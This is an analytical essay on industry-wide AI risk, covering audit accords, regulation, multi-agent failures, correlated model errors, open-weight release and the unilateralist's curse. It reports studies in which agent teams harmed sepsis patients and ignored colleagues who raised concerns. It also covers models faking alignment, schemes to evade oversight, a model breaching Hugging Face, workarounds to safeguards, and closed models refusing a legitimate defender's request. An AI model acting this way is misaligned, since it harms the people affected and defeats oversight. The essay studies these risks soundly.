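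Published assessments of real companies vary as well. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers for its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, received grades in the D range.

Two of those five, xAI and Meta, later signed the Accord, which is some evidence that it did not attract only companies with the best safety reputations. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so they partly measure openness. No company received more than a D for preparing for existential risks, so a standard based on the best current practice could still be too low.

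### What a shared standard could achieve

Large differences between companies are also the best argument for auditing all of them. If people used the five invented models equally often, the average cheating rate would be 24.6%. If the three best models halved their rates, the average would fall only to 23.3%. If a common standard brought the two worst down to 10% each and the others stayed the same, the average would fall to 6.6%.

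Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the Accord as a start that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Even a modest standard can greatly reduce total harm if the weakest companies have to improve to meet it, though the best may hardly have to change. But this requires a standard that specifies results, which the Accord does not yet contain.

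A common requirement can also remove the disadvantage of acting first. Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that they compete with one another and face pressure from investors and a White House worried about China. Proposals by the companies for a slowdown therefore depend on the companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation.

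The same applies to thorough audits that delay a release. In Gan's three-lab example, a lab that waits alone loses mostly by falling behind in the contest for the prize, and it avoids that loss if every lab waits equally long. The Accord doesn't ensure equal waits, because a company that finishes a quick audit can release its model while a more careful rival is still testing.

The signatories could use their regular meetings to agree on the length and scope of audits. Gan notes that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since competitors normally may not coordinate how they do business. But US Justice Department guidance provides for weighing the effects of joint work on standards rather than treating all of it as illegal. Gan's model supports distinguishing safety standards from agreements on prices or output.

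Legislation could reach companies that refuse to sign. In July 2026, two Republican members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced the FRONTIER Act with support from both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that depend on a developer's size.

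Desai worries that expensive audits would shut out smaller firms. Lighter duties for those firms would address this, but a dangerous model built by one of them would then face weaker checks. Gan points out that even a binding version of the Accord would let each lab choose its own pace of development.

### Who is responsible for the total

The signatories declare in the Accord that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This sentence makes nobody responsible for the safety of the industry as a whole.

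California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has a similar structure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the Accord. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Each violation can lead to a fine of up to $1 million.

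SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each large developer therefore assesses its own contribution. Developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use of their models, and from 2027 the office must publish an annual report that combines information about incidents. These duties come closest to an industry-wide view, but a count of past incidents is not an estimate of future risk, and the law sets no limit on total risk.

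In the European Union, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on "systemic risk", which in EU law means a risk from the most capable models that could have a significant effect across the Union, not the combined risk from all developers. A developer that signs the chapter assesses the systemic risks from its own models and decides whether they are acceptable. The EU's AI Office supervises these developers, and a scientific panel can alert it to a model that poses such a risk. Neither is responsible for adding up the risk from all developers and keeping the total below a limit.

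Someone with that task would have to work backwards from an acceptable total to a standard for each company. Suppose a government wanted to keep industry risk below 1% a year, and each lab's failures were independent. With six equally risky labs, each could have at most a 0.17% chance of causing the harm in a year, and with twelve the limit would fall to 0.08%. A lab could therefore fail the standard because new competitors had entered the market, without becoming any more dangerous itself.

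## Models that are safe alone and unsafe together

Even if every audit were correct and each model on the market really was safe when tested alone, the models could be unsafe together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Errors that are tolerable in one system can compound in a network. Systems that each serve their own user faithfully can conflict if the users want different things. A group of systems may also have dangerous abilities that none of its members has.

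### Two harmless abilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* formalizes the last of these possibilities as a theorem. It treats an AI agent as a set of abilities, with rules by which some abilities produce others. In the smallest example, the abilities are a, b and a forbidden ability f, and the only rule is that any agent with both a and b also gets f.

- The first agent has only a. The rule does not apply, so it cannot reach f.
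- The second agent has only b, so it cannot reach f either.
- Together they have a and b, and the rule gives them f.

The example depends on a rule that requires two abilities together. If every rule required only one ability, any ability that two agents could gain together would already be available to one of them alone.

Inferring from the whole to its parts is valid in this model, because gaining an ability never removes another. If a group cannot reach f, no member can. But testing every pair would not show that a larger group is safe. If f requires three abilities and each of three agents has a different one, every pair is safe but the three together are not. Testing every group of three would also take many more tests, since forty AI models form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three.

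The paper proposes listing the smallest sets of abilities that lead to something forbidden, then checking whether a group's pooled abilities contain any of these sets. The check is quick once the list exists, but compiling the list can take an impractical amount of computation and requires knowing the rules first.

The theorem shows that dangerous combinations can exist, not how common they are. It assumes that agents pool all their abilities and never lose any, whereas real systems may refuse to cooperate or fail to understand each other. The paper acknowledges that its example is deliberately simple and that logicians and security researchers already knew of the effect. It found that 42.6% of 900 records of AI agents using several tools included a step that needed two or more abilities together. Such steps are therefore common in ordinary work, but the records do not show that any caused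 harm. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that people can misuse combinations of models that are each safe alone.

### Teams of careful agents

Groups of agents can also behave badly when nobody is trying to misuse them. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. In ten of the tasks, the agents wrote a consulting proposal, such as one for a regional bank that wanted higher profits.

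With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Human raters who did not know who had written the proposals gave teams an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1 and single agents 0.72. Single agents refused more tasks, but about 78% of the gap in the automated ethics scores remained after the researchers removed the refusals. In the transcripts, agents with narrow jobs seldom considered ethics, and some stopped emailing colleagues who raised concerns.

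The effect varies by model and task. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in the consulting tasks and in a medical task but stayed the same in a news task. The GPT models showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied the medical and news tasks in more detail with five Claude models. In the medical task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose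 between them.

Either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers wrote each program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases on average than the single agent's, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

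In the news task, agents wrote a program to recommend articles, and the safety score was the share of recommendations that were not misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17 points. So a model whose teams do well on one task may do very badly on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the medical gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only four points higher after the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, since something else could cause both the behaviours and the scores. The link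 was also weaker in the news task.

Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable fix combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any part of it. Nobody has that role across the companies that signed the White House Accord.

These experiments start with agents that behave fairly well alone, which is a weaker condition than being safe. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly notes that none of the studies it reviews establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. But good behaviour in tests of single agents is the evidence developers usually have. The larger limitation is that each team consisted of copies of one model working for one employer, so the results provide little evidence about how different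 companies' models would interact. Group size may also matter. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that bias in groups of language models does not change in proportion to the number of members, so a test of a small group may not show how a large one would behave.

### Two firms and one algorithm

Models that never interact can still cause harm together if they make the same mistakes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of identical crops. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

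In the model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human reviewer or a shared algorithm, which is more accurate. The reviewers' errors are independent, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. In one of the ranking models Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking's probability is multiplied by a fixed factor, less than 1, for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. If that factor is 0.5 for the reviewers and about 0.457 for the algorithm, the reviewers put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

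| The firm uses | Rival uses its own reviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reviewer | 1.241 | 1.228 |
| The algorithm | 1.279 | 1.237 |

Each firm does better with the hiring algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, both do slightly worse than they would with two separate, less accurate reviewers. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires her, and this happens 12.6% of the time. With separate reviewers, the second firm may still hire her if the first doesn't, and both miss her only 11.6% of the time. Inferring that an algorithm must improve hiring overall because it improves any one firm's hiring would be a fallacy of composition.

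The loss is small in this example. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples, it ranges from about 0.2% with three firms to about 4% with two. They also show that sharing an algorithm makes no difference under some assumptions and can help under others. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But one bad hire does limited damage, and shared mistakes matter much more when safety depends on at least one of several systems detecting a danger.

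### Shared mistakes across companies

Using models from different companies would solve the problem if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

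Having the same developer raised agreement between models by only two to seven percentage points. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. Buying from several suppliers may therefore provide less protection as models improve.

But models can agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict simply because some wrong answers would tempt almost anyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how tempting each wrong answer was from the choices of other models. They then scored agreement between pairs drawn from 38 models, with 0 as the agreement expected by chance and 1 as the maximum. They judged how similar two models were by how well a file-compression program could compress their combined answers to unrelated questions.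 The most similar pairs scored 0.167 on average and the least similar 0.086. Even very different models thus share some errors beyond chance, but choosing dissimilar models might halve this excess agreement.

Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking each other. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. Checking how confident the models are may not catch these errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were confident in some of the same wrong answers, though it compared them on only 46 questions.

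Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared errors probably explain only part of the difference.

### Safeguards with the same weaknesses

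Safeguards can also share weaknesses, which makes combining them less useful. In October 2025, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them.

Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training: reinforcement learning from human feedback, a version in which an AI gives the feedback, and training a strong model on a weaker one's judgments. By the paper's assessment, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

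- AI abilities advance very far or very suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in general.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models apply what they learned in alignment training in dangerous ways when they meet new situations.

Other combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and adjust patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty. Only the last of the seven conditions listed above clearly threatens both techniques, though nobody knows yet whether they work well together.

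The paper calls its assessment highly exploratory. The assessment rests on theoretical argument, not experiments, and does not estimate how likely each condition is. But if most labs rely on the same cheap techniques, one of these conditions could defeat safeguards at all of them at once.

### Groups that are better than their members

Judging a group by its individual members can also make the group look worse than it is. If three models each give a wrong answer 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them are wrong only 2.8% of the time. The table shows how this rate changes with more models and shared errors. In the third column, half of each model's errors come from a common cause that makes every model wrong at once.

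| Models voting | Majority wrong if errors are independent | If half of each model's errors are shared | If errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 5.0% | 10% |

Three models with partly shared errors are still much more reliable than one. But adding more models soon stops helping, because voting can't correct a mistake that all the models make.

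A vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so a person who could check the minority's answers might do much better than the vote.

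### Safety cases for components

Whether a model is safe depends partly on what a customer combines it with. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw on research into industrial disasters to argue that accidents can happen when no component has failed. They also describe how Boeing reused a subsystem from a military tanker in its 737 MAX. The company told regulators that the subsystem's success in the tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the 737 MAX version differed in important ways, nobody told the pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

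Many industries manage such risks with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety case can include analyses of both the whole system and its components. Several leading AI developers now refer to safety cases in their frameworks, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes their adoption as limited and their suitability for general-purpose AI as contested.

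Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that developers supply safety cases for their models as components. They tested the idea on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of their software. Google DeepMind had already published a safety case arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals. RobotCorp could not rely on it, for three reasons:

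- It covered use inside Google and assumed Google's own oversight, which a customer does not get with the model.
- Barrett and colleagues took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion in damage, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit of $10 million.
- Google DeepMind and outside reviewers had both identified objections that remained unresolved.

A component safety case would state the conditions under which its claims hold and what the customer must do to meet them. It would also describe how the model can fail or be attacked, and report the model's abilities in enough detail for customers to design their own controls. Barrett and colleagues point to similar requirements in IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and EN 50129, which are safety standards for electronic systems, road vehicles and railways.

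Such a document could warn a customer against giving a model an ability that would be dangerous when combined with those it already has. The customer would still have to show that the finished product was safe, and that argument would not cover other customers' products that the product might interact with.

It may also be hard to write a component case for the most capable models. The simplest argument is that a model cannot cause serious harm, but Barrett and colleagues expect this argument to fail as models become more capable. A developer could instead argue that its model is so well aligned that it would not cause harm in any setting. Barrett and colleagues know of no safety case that makes this argument, which leaves customers to design their own controls and prove that they work.

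## Publishing model weights

A component safety case protects people only if the customer follows the case's conditions. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot enforce any conditions, because users can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards with further training.

Two common arguments about open weights generalize from a single release or a single lab. The first is that open release in general adds little risk because the latest open model adds little to what people could already download. This fails when small additions accumulate. The second is that if it would be dangerous for one leading lab to publish its work, it would be dangerous for all of them to do so. Whether this is true depends on the kind of harm, because openness could make misuse easier and still slow the race between labs.

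### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that most research on misuse does not establish how much open models add to dangers that already existed. A language model may give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, for example, but so does the internet. They propose six steps for assessing each kind of misuse:

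1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with older technology or closed models.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

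They applied these steps to seven earlier studies, on topics from phishing to bioweapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six may still have been right about the danger, but none showed by itself that open models had increased it.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk. People had adapted open image models to depict particular victims, and many of these models run on a laptop or phone. For automated discovery of software flaws, they found little marginal risk, because attackers had used similar tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. Low marginal risk for one kind of misuse is therefore no reason to expect low marginal risk for another.

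The finding on software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not greatly shift the balance towards attackers. The second assumption now looks doubtful. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Defenders had found and repaired these flaws first, but publishing the repairs showed attackers where to look.

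Kapoor and colleagues do not offer their framework as a complete guide to release decisions. It does not weigh risks against benefits, cover dangers nobody has thought of, or get developers to coordinate.

### When each release becomes the next baseline

The framework lets an assessor choose the baseline, and that choice can change the answer. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on troubleshooting and practical knowledge in biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Compared with those models, gpt-oss-120b added little. But the best models in the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so open models as a group may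 have added a great deal compared with the technology of 2023.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which of these comparisons they make. It recommends that they name their baseline and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

The table shows how small steps in general capability add up. It gives the scores of five open-weight models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

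| Model | Weights published | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated version | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

No model scored more than four points above the one before it, and the confidence intervals of consecutive models overlap heavily. An assessor who compared each model only with its predecessor might have found no clear improvement at any step. Yet the scores rose by more than nine points in eleven months, more than the gap Epoch AI measured between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the first and last intervals do not overlap. The index measures ability rather than danger, but someone assessing marginal risk could miss a gradual increase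 in danger in the same way.

Open weights also make the baseline hard to lower again, because nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. When companies match a rival's weak safeguards, by contrast, the rival can later strengthen those safeguards or withdraw its model, and the companies lose their excuse.

Suppose twelve developers take turns publishing one model a month, each slightly better than the last. If one skips its turn, attackers wait an extra month for a better model, but if all twelve stop, attackers still have the old model a year later. Each developer can correctly say that its own release gives attackers better tools only a month sooner, but it would be a fallacy of composition to infer that all twelve releases together make only a month's difference.

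A fixed baseline would reveal the total increase in risk, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that a developer held to one could fall behind if others continue with weaker safeguards. The baseline can also improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that better defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. For example, a hospital that has repaired its software is safer from every model, open or closed.

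### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models lag behind closed ones, which limits how much one more release can add and gives defenders time to prepare. In its latest estimate, from 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability.

The UK's AI Security Institute published its own comparison in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed to between four and seven.

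| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

These figures do not show a clear trend, because they come from different tests. When AISI made its comparison, no open model had matched the large jump in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon one would. *How far behind are open models?* combined results from 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the longer lag may be closer to the truth.

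Once an open model catches up, it may be much cheaper to use. In AISI's simulated network attack, a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19 per run but did worse.

Developers kept releasing open-weight models through the second half of 2026. In July, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the investor Tunguz. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's models a commercial success. Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, The Next Web reported, and Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December.

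Models as large as Kimi K3 need expensive hardware. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore predicts that the danger from the largest open models will come mainly from well-resourced attackers. The cost of hardware offers only temporary protection. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match a frontier model's performance within a year.

### What staying closed achieves

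The effect of one developer's decision to withhold its model's weights depends on how that model compares with the best open one. If Amazon had kept Ergo's weights private, an attacker who wanted help with code could have used Kimi K3 instead. But if a leading US lab published its best model's weights, open models would catch up with the frontier immediately, and defenders would lose about half a year of preparation.

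That half-year depends on every leading lab holding back its weights, because attackers can download whatever any one of them publishes. As with Claude Mythos Preview, one lab's restraint helps only until someone else releases a comparable model.

Until then, the difference in safeguards can be large. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cyber and biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete its cyber test. Closed models have weaknesses too. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of models from xAI and Google. But a company can fix a closed model for all its users at once, while a fix to an open model protects only the users who install it.

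Keeping a model's weights private can also prevent accidents that don't involve attackers. Ordinary businesses often train an open model further on their own data, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that even harmless data can weaken the model's safeguards. The developer of a closed model can test for this and limit such training, whatever other developers publish.

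### Defence, research and competition

Open-weight models can help defenders when closed models block their requests. When OpenAI's unreleased model breached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack code. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis didn't send the attack data, or the credentials in it, outside the company.

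Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stopped this attack could stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated. He told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. The incident shows that a capable defender benefits from having an open model ready. It is weaker evidence about organisations with few security staff, which attackers may exploit most.

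Researchers also need weights for some safety work, such as studying how a model represents information internally. Companies regularly retire closed models, which makes earlier experiments hard to repeat, while a published model remains available. Kapoor and colleagues add that weights alone are not always enough. A researcher tracing the source of a model's biases also needs its training data, which developers seldom release.

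The effect on competition is less certain. Startups can build products on an open model without paying to train one. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues estimated that retraining the Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million. But open weights do little to reduce concentration among chip makers, and a company whose open model becomes an industry standard can gain influence over everyone who builds on it. The *International AI Safety Report* described the overall effect on market concentration as an important gap in the evidence.

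It is also uncertain whether open models make shared failures more or less likely. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to make AI products more varied because users can adapt them. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, warn in their framework that when many products rely on a few open models, a flaw in one model can spread to all the products built on it.

The benefits of a release also depend on what is already available. If Ergo adds little risk because attackers have Kimi K3, it probably adds little for defenders who have Kimi K3 too. A developer that compares its model's marginal risk with the total benefits of openness overstates the case for open release, and a critic who compares the total risk with one model's marginal benefit understates it.

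### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten developers each have a model that could help people make biological weapons, and nobody has yet published anything similar. Suppose also that publishing it would do more harm than good, but each developer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If ten developers each independently have a 5% chance of publishing a model's weights when they shouldn't, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 40%. If one developer promises never to publish, that chance falls only to 37%. To bring it down to 5%, each of the ten could make this mistake only about one time in 195.

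Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can happen even if everyone wants only the common good. In their model, each party estimates the value of an action with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average, but the highest one decides whether anyone acts. If the action's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single party would wrongly act 16% of the time. With five parties, the chance that at least one does is 58%.

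In 1859, Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have brought rabbits, but it took only one person to misjudge the danger, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

AI developers also profit from releasing model weights, which probably makes them more likely to misjudge the danger than the well-meaning parties in the theoretical model. Their errors may not be independent. If all ten rely on the same flawed test and always err together, the chance of a mistaken release is only 5%, but when it happens, all ten publish.

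Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies:

- The parties can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. This may be slow, and it may not lead to agreement. If the information itself is dangerous, sharing it may cause the harm they want to avoid.
- Each party can allow for the fact that its decision matters most when everyone else has decided against acting. In one example, this means that a party should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, instead of zero, when there are two parties, and above 1 when there are four.
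- The parties can defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote, even if they privately disagree. If they cannot hold a vote, each can act only if it expects that most of the others would approve.

The third remedy has worked before. In 1974, a large group of American biologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

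National laws may not be enough for open weights, because once one country allows its developers to publish a model, people anywhere can download it. If developers defer to national law, the curse recurs among governments. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that developers also have no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiers of openness that depend on how well a developer has assessed the risk and shown the model to be safe.

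### The cost of too much caution

A rule that prevents harmful releases can also block good ones. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when an action needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic party decides. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which any party can act alone and so the most optimistic one decides.

The next table compares three rules for ten developers whose errors are independent. In this invented example, each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly approving publication of a harmful model and a 30% chance of wrongly opposing publication of a beneficial one.

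| Who must approve publication | A harmful model is published | A beneficial model is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 40% | Less than 0.001% |
| More than half | Less than 0.001% | 15% |
| All ten | Almost never | 97% |

A majority vote looks best here only because the developers' errors are independent. A vote among developers also leaves out the people a release would affect. Bostrom and colleagues discuss widening the electorate for this reason. They also discuss excluding any party that wants a vote but would not accept the result.

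They also concede that past cases may not support conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act alone usually do far more good than harm, and that punishment, loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ideas already discourage them. It accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution, but argues that opponents of an action should point to specific harms instead of a general rule.

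This objection is strong against a general duty to conform, but weaker for the most dangerous model weights. Published weights cannot be taken back, while too much caution mostly causes delay because the developer can still publish later. Delay can still do harm, as it would have to Hugging Face if nobody had published a model as capable as GLM-5.2 before July.

### If every lab published everything

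In Bostrom and colleagues' model, openness looks more dangerous as the number of possible publishers grows. Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about how fast labs race. In his three-lab model, labs race because each wants to get ahead and counts only its own share of the danger. If every lab published every capability finding at once, both reasons would disappear.

All the labs would then work from one shared frontier, which would advance according to their average research share, z. With N labs, each lab's expected payoff becomes

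U = e^(−H(z)) · e^(−rT(z)) · (B + Π/N)

where H is the industry's cumulative hazard, T the date when all the labs arrive, r the discount rate, B the business each lab keeps and Π the prize. A lab's chance of winning the prize is always 1/N, so extra speed no longer improves it. And because research at any lab moves the frontier for all of them, a lab that delays the frontier by a month reduces the whole industry's hazard and not just its own third.

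Each lab would therefore accept delay on the same terms as under a common rule, and average capability research would fall from 50% of compute to 0.06%, the same level as under that rule. If being faster no longer helped a lab win the prize but each lab kept its own frontier, research would fall only to 0.33%.

When the danger comes from racing, then, the fact that openness is harmful for one lab does not show that it is harmful as a general practice. A lab that publishes alone gives its rivals its findings and receives nothing in return, while they keep competing. Gan does not calculate this case, but such a lab would presumably lose its lead without slowing the race much.

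Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of his ideal:

- Labs publish late, so the publisher keeps a head start. By his formula, a head start of four months over two level rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 40%, which restores part of the incentive to race.
- Labs keep some research private, and each can try to get ahead with it. A lab that publishes only a model's weights may still keep its training data and methods secret.
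- Foreign rivals can read what labs publish. Gan's model leaves them out, so it does not show whether they would slow down too or use the findings to catch up.

Full publication would in effect be another common rule, and it would also need enforcement, because a lab that secretly kept a major finding could get ahead of the labs that had shared theirs.

The result does not extend to misuse, because Gan's hazard comes from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. A terrorist who downloads a model is dangerous no matter how slowly the labs develop the next one. For misuse, publication by every lab is at least as dangerous as publication by one. Labs could avoid part of the problem by sharing their capability findings with each other and keeping model weights private, if nobody leaked or stole the findings.
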